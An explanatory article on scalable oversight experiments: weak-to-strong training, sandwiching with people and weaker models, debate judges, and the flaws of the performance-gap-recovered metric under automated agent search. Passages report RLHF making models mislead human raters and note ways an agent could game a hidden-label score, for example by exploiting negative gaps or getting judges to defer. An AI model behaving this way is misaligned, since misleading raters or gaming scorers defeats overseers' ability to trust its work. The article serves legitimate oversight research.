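# Hidden ground-truth labels in weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments as a target for automated search for oversight methods

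## Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks where the systems may be more capable than the people supervising them. In much of its experimental work, researchers pick a task whose correct answers they already have, hide those answers from the supervisor, and use them only to score the result. This gives each supervision method a numerical score. In 2026, researchers used AI agents to search for methods that raise that score.

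### When the judge cannot tell good from bad

Developers steer language models largely by judging what the models produce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they rated highly. Developers usually train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer, and then optimise the main model against those predictions.

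All of this depends on raters being able to tell a good output from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced the main experiment in this area, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human rater could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

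The failure also appears on much smaller tasks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct, then compared their judgments with the known answers. RLHF did not make the model better at either task, but it increased the rate at which people accepted wrong answers (the false positive rate) by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Human preferences are also unreliable to begin with. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare texts, secretly swapped some of their stated preferences, and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

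Experts' answers can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with answers from the specialists who contributed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run code. The graders had at first marked several of these 49 wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found that the mistakes were in the specialists' own solutions. Using the original marks as a training signal would have penalised the model for correct answers.

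The usual definition of scalable oversight comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Supervision here can mean labels, reward signals or written critiques. An older definition, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), is more about making good use of limited human attention. The difference is fairly large, because a supervisor who lacks the necessary skill could not do the job even with more time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which presents both definitions, finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

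Some proposed methods try to improve the supervisor, for example by having another model write critiques or by breaking a problem into pieces that a person can check. Weak-to-strong methods, the main concern here, mostly leave the supervision unchanged and try to get the trained model to generalise correctly despite the supervisor's mistakes.

### Hiding the answers

Researchers cannot tell whether a new way of supervising a model works if nobody can judge the model's outputs. They therefore test supervision methods on tasks with known answers, called gold labels or ground-truth labels. In a hidden-label testbed, the experimenters keep these labels from the supervisor and from whoever is looking for better methods, and use them only for scoring.

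Bowman and colleagues worked with human supervisors in a design called sandwiching. Non-experts use a model on a task beyond their own ability, and experts judge how well the non-experts did. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that an existing labelled test set can replace the experts when the questions are multiple-choice. Without experts, however, it is harder to say how well the model could have done under really good supervision, which would otherwise serve as a reference point.

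One example is judging which of two chat replies is better, as a reward model must. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, includes a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. One reply correctly states that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Another is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". One reward model gave the correct reply 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, barely distinguishing them. It gave a longer version of the wrong reply 4.66. A person who remembers only that the cat is somehow both dead and alive would probably judge the replies no better.

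The source of the gold label depends on the task. For the chat items in RM-Bench, human annotators checked that the good reply was factually correct and that the bad one contained an error. RM-Bench uses unit tests for code and reference answers for maths. When the question is which reply is better overall, there is no fact to look up, and the label is closer to a filtered vote. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent ratings for each pair of replies, kept the three that agreed most, and averaged them. They dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart.

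A "gold" label is one the experimenters treat as correct, and sometimes they are mistaken. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, sorts apparent model errors into real errors, correct answers that the grader failed to recognise, and cases where the problem or its reference solution was defective. In a hidden-label testbed, a model that answers an item correctly is marked wrong if the gold label is wrong.

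### The weak-to-strong pipeline

Burns and colleagues took people out of the experiment altogether. In their version a small language model plays the human supervisor and a much larger one plays the model that outclasses it. They drew both from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, in which the largest model had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. (Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text; fine-tuning is the shorter training on a particular task that follows.) With a dataset of paired chat replies, the procedure goes like this:

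1. Split the training data in half, and fine-tune the small model on one half with gold labels. This is the *weak supervisor*, or teacher.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half, without looking at the gold labels there.
3. Fine-tune the large model on those weak labels. This is the *strong student*.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on gold labels. Its performance is the *strong ceiling*, and it restores the reference point that goes missing when no expert takes part.
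5. Test all three on fresh items, scoring them against gold labels.

In step 2, the teacher scores both replies. Its label is the probability that the second reply is better, computed as σ(s₂ − s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the teacher were the reward model from the cat example, it would score the correct reply 4.48 and the long wrong one 4.66. The difference is 0.18, so the student would train on a label that gives the wrong reply about a 54% probability of being better.

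Although the experiment studies what to do without gold labels, Step 1 trains the supervisor on them to produce one with believable limits. A small model that has learned what it can from correct answers still gets many items wrong, and its errors come from limited ability rather than random noise. After that, the gold labels should affect only the ceiling and the score. In practice this separation was not complete. Burns and colleagues say they checked students against gold labels many times while working on their methods, though they held back GPT-4 itself and about half of their language datasets throughout.

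They report performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures what share of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong ceiling the student closes. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. When a teacher at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap. On OpenAI's own data for comparing chat replies, it usually recovered only about a tenth.

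### Why the student can beat its teacher

It isn't obvious that the student should outperform the teacher. Training pushes it to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, and with unlimited data it should learn to do so perfectly, which would make the PGR zero.

There is reason to hope for more because the student has already learned a great deal in pretraining. A large model's pretraining data, for example, covers quantum superposition many times. The model still needs an indication of which task to perform on the two replies. Weak labels can give that indication even when a fair number of them are wrong, provided that "choose the factually correct reply" fits them better than any other task the model could easily do. Researchers call this elicitation, because the labels bring out an ability the model already has instead of teaching it from scratch.

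How well this works depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial teachers. In one test, they flipped gold labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as a weak model's. The errors had no pattern to learn, and students became substantially more accurate than their training labels. In another test, they gave the teacher a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce the teacher's verdicts exactly, and students improved very little on the teacher. In the most extreme version, they wrote the teacher's verdict into every prompt, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

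Real weak models fall between these extremes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on chat comparisons often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as the student began to copy the teacher's errors. Stopping at the peak would help, but finding the peak requires the gold labels, so Burns and colleagues count this as cheating and report it only for comparison. More encouragingly, larger students copied the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did on the language tasks.

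That last result may make the approach look better than it is. A small model's errors are apparently hard for a large model to imitate, whereas future models trained on huge amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, errors included. Burns and colleagues raise this concern, and they also worry that pretraining text already shows people doing many of the test tasks, which could make the ability easier to bring out than a superhuman one would be. An experiment with images partly answers the worry about pretraining. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had never seen a classification label in pretraining, and the students still recovered about half of the gap.

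### Handing the search to agents

Once the data and models are in place, the pipeline can produce a score without human judgement. This makes it well suited to a research agent, which is a language model that uses tools to propose methods, write code, run experiments and read the results without step-by-step human direction.

Agents can already produce research in quantity, but judging its quality is harder. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on open-ended theoretical problems, and estimated that they would need months to fully review a few weeks' output. They also cite controlled trials in which human reviewers caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript. Open-ended research by agents is therefore itself a scalable oversight problem, with the human reviewer as the weak supervisor.

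An automatic score avoids this problem, at least for the narrow outcome it measures. The UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success can be verified and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. It argues that research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) has unusually many fuzzy tasks, and that on the hardest of these, human approval does not show that the work is correct. Raising the PGR on a given testbed is about as crisp as alignment research gets. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that earlier discovery systems, which paired a generator of ideas with an automatic scorer, still needed a person to formulate the problem and supply an evaluator that took few resources to run; here the hidden labels provide that evaluator.

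*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) put this into practice with agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers chose a weak and a strong model small enough to fine-tune in less than two hours. They removed all training and test labels from the agents' sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where the agents worked. To test a method, an agent had to send its predictions to a scoring service, a separate program that held the gold labels and returned only a score. The agents achieved a far higher score than the researchers had by hand. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), acknowledges that the team chose this problem because it is unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

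Hidden labels can score an oversight method only on problems that somebody has already solved, but people want these methods for problems that nobody has. A high score on a testbed doesn't establish that a method will work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues report that their agents were particularly good at finding tricks specific to the data and models in front of them, and recommend testing on entirely new datasets. In early tests of transfer, Anthropic describes mixed results on maths and coding tasks and no significant gain in a trial on a production model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study of other alignment problems, found that agents' methods did carry over to a held-out benchmark and a much larger model. It is still unclear how much the methods that agents find by searching against hidden labels depend on the particular datasets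 and model pairs (one weak supervisor with one strong student) used in the search.

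## Sandwiching experiments with people and with weaker models

Sandwiching, in which people supervise the model, is older than weak-to-strong training. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 and chose the name because the model's ability at the task is between that of non-experts and experts.

### Cotra's proposal

Bowman and colleagues define the roles more exactly. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but without help they can neither do it reliably nor check a model's attempt. The experts take part only at the end. The model has most of what the task requires but does not reliably apply it. A model counts as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on some good examples, would make it perform well. It counts as misaligned on that task if it is capable but still performs poorly when simply asked.

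Cotra uses medical advice as an example. A large language model has learned from more medical research than any one doctor, but also from much outdated research and amateur opinion. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only the sound advice out of it, without help from doctors or expert-written material such as medical textbooks. Using expert-written examples would turn the experiment into ordinary supervised learning.

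The experiment has two versions, which measure different things. In Cotra's original version, the non-experts train the model. For example, people fluent in both English and French might train a translation model with demonstrations and ratings, and people who know only one of the languages would then try to train an equally good one. This version compares two trained models, much as in weak-to-strong training. In the simpler version, the non-expert talks to a fixed model and then gives an answer, so the score measures how well the person and the model do together. Bowman and colleagues chose the simpler version and argue that success there is nearly as informative, since the resulting answers could later serve as training data.

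They also describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, with no outside check on whether they should be. Experts then assess the result. In the outer loop, the researchers use that assessment to revise the oversight technique and start again. The goal is a technique that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because the outer loop won't be available for tasks beyond every expert. A research agent that searches for oversight methods automates the outer loop, with gold labels in place of the experts.

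### People working with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and participants lacked the specialist knowledge that many of them need. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers allowed five minutes per question, so participants did not have time to read a whole story.

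Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant (a 52-billion-parameter language model) and then 100 different questions alone. They could ask the assistant anything and could reset the conversation, which was useful because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. The accuracies were as follows.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
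| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either alone. They can't have just copied its answers, since that would have given them at most about 67%. According to their notes, on MMLU they trusted the assistant on facts and distrusted it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between, and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY they asked for a quotation from the story and searched the text to check it.

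Individual participants using the model closed a little over half of the gap between unaided accuracy and the expert figure on MMLU, and a little under two-thirds on QuALITY. The expert figures are rough, and neither is a measured ceiling like the one in a weak-to-strong experiment. The MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who read without a time limit.

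The experiment also departed from the protocol by showing participants the correct answer after they answered each question. Bowman and colleagues did this so that people would notice which strategies worked and try more of them, but they acknowledge that it removes one of the main difficulties, knowing when a method is good enough to rely on. The feedback probably didn't inflate the scores much, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the questions, but it gave participants gold labels that the supervisors they stand in for would not have.

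They also dropped one participant from each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided and so were not really non-experts at these tasks. Excluding them was hard to avoid, but it removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

More worryingly, the group's most confident answers were wrong more often than their confidence implied. With the assistant, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the group was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. If these people had been supervising a real model, nearly one in five of their most confident MMLU labels would have been wrong, and they would have had no way to tell which.

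### Putting a weaker model in the person's place

Experiments with people usually take several weeks to set up, and the instructions and interface often need many rounds of revision. Artificial sandwiching, proposed in 2022, replaces the non-expert with a second language model that cannot do the task alone, because it is less capable or lacks some information, such as a document too long for it to read. Once the basic set-up works, researchers can try a new oversight strategy in hours, but they get no practice working with real people and no evidence about the particular ways people and models misunderstand each other.

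The main difficulty is that the two models may differ only in ability. Suppose the assistant is right on 80% of questions and the supervisor on 60%, and the assistant always gives its honest best answer. A supervisor that copies every answer scores 80%. Overruling the assistant improves the supervisor's expected score only on questions where the supervisor is more likely to be right, and a smaller version of the same model may have few of those. The best strategy is then to defer almost always, which involves no oversight and would fail badly with an assistant that had a reason to mislead. Scoring against gold labels can't reveal this problem, because a correct answer gets full marks however the supervisor arrived at it.

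Researchers therefore have to introduce the conflict deliberately. They could corrupt the assistant, for example by making a strong chess program occasionally recommend a bad move, so that the weaker player has to work out when to follow its advice. The more common solution is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks one. Since one debater usually has to defend a wrong answer, the judge can't simply defer to the strong model. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong.

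### Debates in front of a handicapped judge

Many debate experiments withhold a text from the judge. The debaters can read and quote a QuALITY story, while the judge sees only the question and the arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and note that debate can beat consultancy when the story is hidden, but that the advantage weakens when the judge can read it too. Some of the benefit therefore comes from debaters giving the judge evidence from the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks with no hidden article, where the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model. On these tasks, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

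Hiding a text from the judge is convenient, but it poorly imitates the problem of scalable oversight, in which the judge lacks ability and may see everything without being able to follow it. A judge who is only missing a document can recognise the relevant passage once somebody quotes it.

Elasky and colleagues therefore showed the judge the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker judge ruled the solution correct or incorrect. They scored the rulings with macro-F1, using unit tests or the known answer grid as ground truth. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

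Adding a critic improved on consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges did less checking when a critic was present. Among the correct rulings that the researchers reviewed, one judge had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this account of when a critic helps as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

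They also found that the critic's opening statement produced the whole gain and later rounds of argument added nothing. Where the critic helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic, about what the judge would have scored by always adopting the critic's opinion. The judges did check, so they weren't just copying, but nobody had instructed the critic to mislead, and the scores alone can't distinguish careful checking from well-placed trust.

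Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, provide a clearer case of deferring. They took 620 very hard exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative method, the two models looked for the specific point on which they differed, and either could switch to the other's answer. A much weaker judge then read the exchange and gave a final answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with the collaborative method and 49.2% with debate, averaged over judges, datasets and pairs of models.

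Picking one of the two answers at random would give 50%, so the judges did no better after the debates than they would have by guessing. With the collaborative method, the two models agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge for which adoption was measured accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time, so the strong models were in effect settling the questions between themselves. Always taking the answer of the better model in each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than the method achieved, though a judge without gold labels wouldn't know which model that was. Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the models are honest. On that assumption the method does help, but it leaves the judge with almost nothing to do, and such a method can still score well in an artificial sandwiching experiment.

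### Whether model judges behave like human ones

Artificial sandwiching is useful only if a method that helps a weak model would also help a person. Human judges seem to benefit from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

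In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and weaker AI models judge the same debates. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. The 507 human participants were split across five conditions and balanced so that about half held a false belief about the general topic beforehand. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy again produced no gain.

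Results for model judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not statistically significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with people is imperfect because most of these models already knew the answers and had less to gain. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by planting true or false beliefs in the models' instructions, which lowered starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, while three other leading models barely changed. The paper's title is therefore somewhat too strong, but it would be unwise to assume that any particular model is a good substitute for a person.

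The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two methods. When Jiang and colleagues varied the judge for one pair of strong models, their collaborative method beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 points with the two stronger tiers of judge.

### How sandwiching differs from weak-to-strong training

Both designs have a weak supervisor, a strong model and gold labels that neither should see. They differ in most other respects.

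| | Sandwiching with people | Artificial sandwiching | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Non-experts | A weaker model, or one that lacks information | A small fine-tuned model |
| What the supervisor may do | Question the strong model, ask for evidence, compare its answers | The same, within a scripted exchange | Label each training item |
| What researchers try to improve | The instructions and the form of the exchange | The prompts and the form of the exchange | How the student learns from the labels |
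| What the gold labels score | The supervisor's final answers, or a model the supervisor trained | The supervisor's final answers | The student's predictions |
| Time for one trial | Weeks | Hours | Hours or less with small models |

Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training differ most importantly in the direction information moves. In sandwiching, the supervisor learns from the strong model during the exchange, so its judgments can improve. In weak-to-strong training, labels pass only from the supervisor to the student, so any improvement has to come from how the student generalises. The approaches could be combined if a person or a weak model first produced better labels with help, and a strong student then trained on them.

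The two designs can also fail in different ways. A weak-to-strong student may copy its teacher's errors, whereas the supervisor in a sandwiching experiment may accept the strong model's errors, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did when they believed confident false claims.

### What an agent could search over

A research agent can run the outer loop alone only if every participant is a program and the score comes from existing gold labels. Weak-to-strong training meets both conditions, as does artificial sandwiching on multiple-choice questions or on code that has tests. Artificial sandwiching is in some ways easier to search over, because the agent can try a new debate format by changing prompts, without training a model.

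An agent cannot run sandwiching experiments with people on its own. It could write the instructions and analyse the results, but people would still have to do the task to produce each score. For one trial, five participants each answering 100 QuALITY questions at up to five minutes per question would need at most about 42 hours in total, or some $830 at the minimum rate of $20 an hour that Bowman and colleagues report. Recruiting and piloting take longer. A search might need hundreds of trials, and practice with one method could affect how participants perform with the next. Small trials are also imprecise. A participant whose true accuracy is 75% will often score four points higher or lower on 100 questions by chance, so a search would need many more questions or people to detect small improvements. Where no gold labels exist, experts would also have to assess every trial.

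No one appears to have published an experiment in which agents search freely over debate or sandwiching protocols, as Wen and colleagues' Claude agents did over weak-to-strong methods. Some of what such an experiment would need exists. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a common framework for scoring these protocols and gives preliminary results for debate.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest work to an automated search. The task is to write the requirements document for a website that a non-expert user has in mind. The system splits this into a tree of small decisions and, at each one, asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". In most of the experiments, another language model plays the user. It receives the full list of true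 requirements, with instructions to behave like a non-expert. The score is the share of those requirements that the finished document satisfies, as judged by a separate model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the document, the score was 0.359 with ordinary conversation and 0.554 with this system.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the model that asks the questions. In one version the reward depended only on how rarely the simulated user replied "don't care", so the final score played no part in training. The average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, but it fell from 0.500 to 0.487 on the three sections of the document that the researchers left out of training. Adding a reward for matching the true requirements raised those sections to 0.518 and the overall average to 0.559, but it also made the gold answers part of the training signal, so they were no longer hidden. When GPT-5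 wrote the documents and updated the decision tree, both versions improved the left-out sections.

This training optimises an oversight method automatically, but it only adjusts which questions the model generates within a procedure that Zhou and colleagues designed. A research agent could also change the procedure, for example by adding a critic, giving the judge a tool, or splitting the question in a new way.

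An agent with that much freedom would choose protocols that suit the experimenters' judge model, and the reversal that Jiang and colleagues found suggests that it could choose a different protocol if the judge were different. The search would also need some assistants that argue for wrong answers, because otherwise the agent could raise its score just by getting the judge to defer to them. It would be reasonable to let agents search with several quite different model judges and then test the few best protocols on people. Such work has included little human testing so far. Zhou and colleagues tested the full procedure with one real user on ten cases.

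## Performance gap recovered and what it measures

Burns and colleagues calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) from the test scores of their three models, the weak supervisor, the strong student and the strong ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the teacher gets 60% of test items right, the ceiling 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is (0.70 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.5.

Dividing by the gap puts results from different datasets on a common scale. A ten-point gain in accuracy recovers 83% of a 12-point gap but only 25% of a 40-point gap. But the division also causes most of the measure's problems.

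### Noise and small gaps

A model's measured accuracy depends partly on which items are in the test. For true accuracy p and n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.0145 for a student at 70% on 1,000 items. PGR divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling accuracy, so a smaller gap produces a larger standard error. With a gap of 0.20, the standard error of the PGR is about 0.07. If the teacher scores 0.68 and the ceiling 0.72, the standard error is about 0.36, so a student whose true PGR is 0.5 will score below 0.14 or above 0.86 about a third of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.07 would then take 25,000 items.

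These figures include only the sampling error in the student's score. If the researchers tested each of the three models on a separate set of 1,000 items, the standard error at a gap of 0.20 would be nearer 0.09. Using the same items for all three reduces the error, because an unusually easy set raises every score, and a shift common to all three cancels out of the formula.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports one student's accuracy as 0.775 ± 0.009 and its performance gap recovered (PGR) as 0.421 ± 0.042, so the uncertainty in PGR is more than four times as large. An agent that tries many methods and keeps those with the best PGR will also tend to keep methods whose scores were raised by noise.

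### Scores below 0 and above 1

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes some extreme cases, such as experiments in which researchers trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Mistral-7B, a model of similar ability. They trained one student on the weak labels directly. For the other, they asked Mistral-7B each question in several phrasings and gave more weight to the answers it repeated.

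| Dataset and method | Weak | Ceiling | Student | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.092 | −2.43 |
| GSM8K, reweighted | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.85 |
| HellaSwag, plain | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.866 | about 9 |
| HellaSwag, reweighted | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.899 | about −2 |

A negative PGR normally means that the student did worse than its teacher. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the plain student scored only 2.4 points below its teacher, but its PGR was −2.43 because the performance gap was one point. For the same reason, the two students differ by more than 3 in PGR, although their accuracy differs by 3.2 points.

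On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the teacher scored higher than the ceiling model. This makes the gap negative, so the formula ranks the students backwards, giving about 9 to the one that lost accuracy and −2 to the one that beat both reference models. The paper treats PGR as invalid here and leaves those cells blank. An automated scoring service would need an explicit rule for such cases, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by making the student worse.

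A student can score a PGR above 1 by outperforming the ceiling model, since training on gold labels doesn't guarantee the best possible result. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports results averaged over 15 datasets and 12 model pairs. Compared with the strong model before training, the teacher was 4.1 points more accurate, the student 7.4 and the ceiling model 11.2, which implies a PGR of 0.46. But the teacher correctly answered some questions that the ceiling model got wrong. A student that answered correctly wherever either model did would have gained 14.1 points, for a PGR of 1.4. If 14.1 were used as the ceiling instead, the actual student's PGR would fall to 0.33.

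Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a theoretical reason why a student might beat the ceiling. They show that when a student's predictions depend linearly on its training labels, mistakes in weak labels can partly cancel a bias in how the student learns.

### Choosing the ceiling and the floor

A badly trained ceiling model inflates the score. In the first example, suppose the researchers chose a poor learning rate and the gold-label model reached only 0.72 instead of 0.80. The same student's PGR would rise from 0.5 to 0.83.

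The ceiling can also be unfairly low if the student has an advantage the ceiling model lacks. When Burns and colleagues gave their students extra training on the text of chat replies, ignoring which reply people preferred, they gave the ceiling models the same training because it helped those too. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The same issue arises when agents combine several models. One of their methods averages the predictions of 16 students, so a fair ceiling would average 16 models trained on gold labels.

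Some papers deliberately train the student and the ceiling model differently. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses a similar ratio for reasoning tasks, but its student imitates a weak model's written reasoning while its ceiling model learns by reinforcement learning. The paper explicitly allows for the student to exceed the ceiling. This ratio helps judge whether the cheaper training is good enough, but it combines the effect of weak supervision with the effect of using different training methods.

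PGR also depends on the floor. If the student stays at 0.70 and the ceiling at 0.80 but a better teacher scores 0.68, the PGR drops from 0.5 to 0.17. Comparing PGRs across model pairs is therefore risky, and *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no meaningful pattern in how PGR varied across weak models. In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the more accurate student had the lower PGR. The teacher, AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58, while a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42.

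The teacher's accuracy is also a poor predictor of how good its student will be. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better in the first case because it can't represent the teacher's largest errors and so filters them out.

PGR also doesn't compare the student with the strong model before any weak supervision, a comparison that a practical user would want. On chess puzzles, students with much weaker teachers sometimes did worse than the same model did when simply asked for the next move. Such a student could have a positive PGR even though the weak labels had made it worse.

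The other comparison is with training the strong model directly on the gold labels used to train the weak teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes an "outperforming ratio", which is the avoidable error of a strong model trained on the few available gold labels divided by the avoidable error of the weak-to-strong student. A ratio below 1 means the strong model did better when trained on the gold labels than on the weak labels. A high PGR alone is therefore not a reason to use a method on a task that has some gold labels, though this isn't an objection to the testbed.

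### Accuracy, ROC AUC and averages

Burns and colleagues mostly calculate PGR from accuracy. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, used ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Unlike accuracy, ROC AUC depends only on how the model ranks the items, not on the score threshold that separates yes from no.

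PGR measured in accuracy can disagree completely with PGR measured in ROC AUC. Suppose half the test items are correct, and a student ranks every correct item above every incorrect one but scores them all above 0.5, so it accepts everything. Its accuracy is 0.50 and its ROC AUC is 1. If the teacher's accuracy is 0.60 and the ceiling's is 0.80, the student's PGR in accuracy is −0.5. Its PGR in ROC AUC is at least 1 as long as the ceiling's ROC AUC is higher than the teacher's. ROC AUC is better for finding out whether the student has the relevant knowledge. Accuracy seems closer to what a supervisor needs, because someone without gold labels can't check which cut-off works best.

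Datasets with small gaps can dominate the mean PGR, because PGR divides each dataset's gain in accuracy by its gap. A percentage point of accuracy counts 20 times as much with a gap of 0.01 as with a gap of 0.20. Suppose a student closes half of a 0.20 gap on each of nine datasets, but scores three percentage points below its teacher on a tenth, where the gap is 0.01. Its PGR on the tenth is −3, which lowers the mean from 0.5 over the first nine datasets to 0.15 over all ten.

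Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 0.48 instead, and the median is 0.5. Burns and colleagues used medians for their language tasks. A median is stable, but it would still be 0.5 if the tenth result were a severe failure on a dataset with a large gap. EleutherAI reasonably left out four datasets on which the teacher, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, but researchers should decide on such exclusions before an agent starts searching.

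### Methods that ignore the weak labels

The PGR formula does not require the student to learn from its teacher. A method could discard the weak labels, extract the answers already encoded in the strong model, and still get a PGR near 1.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a high-scoring set of labels. A set scores well if the strong model can predict each label from all the others, and it loses points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and usually rejects one that lowers it. The strong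 model then trains on the final labels.

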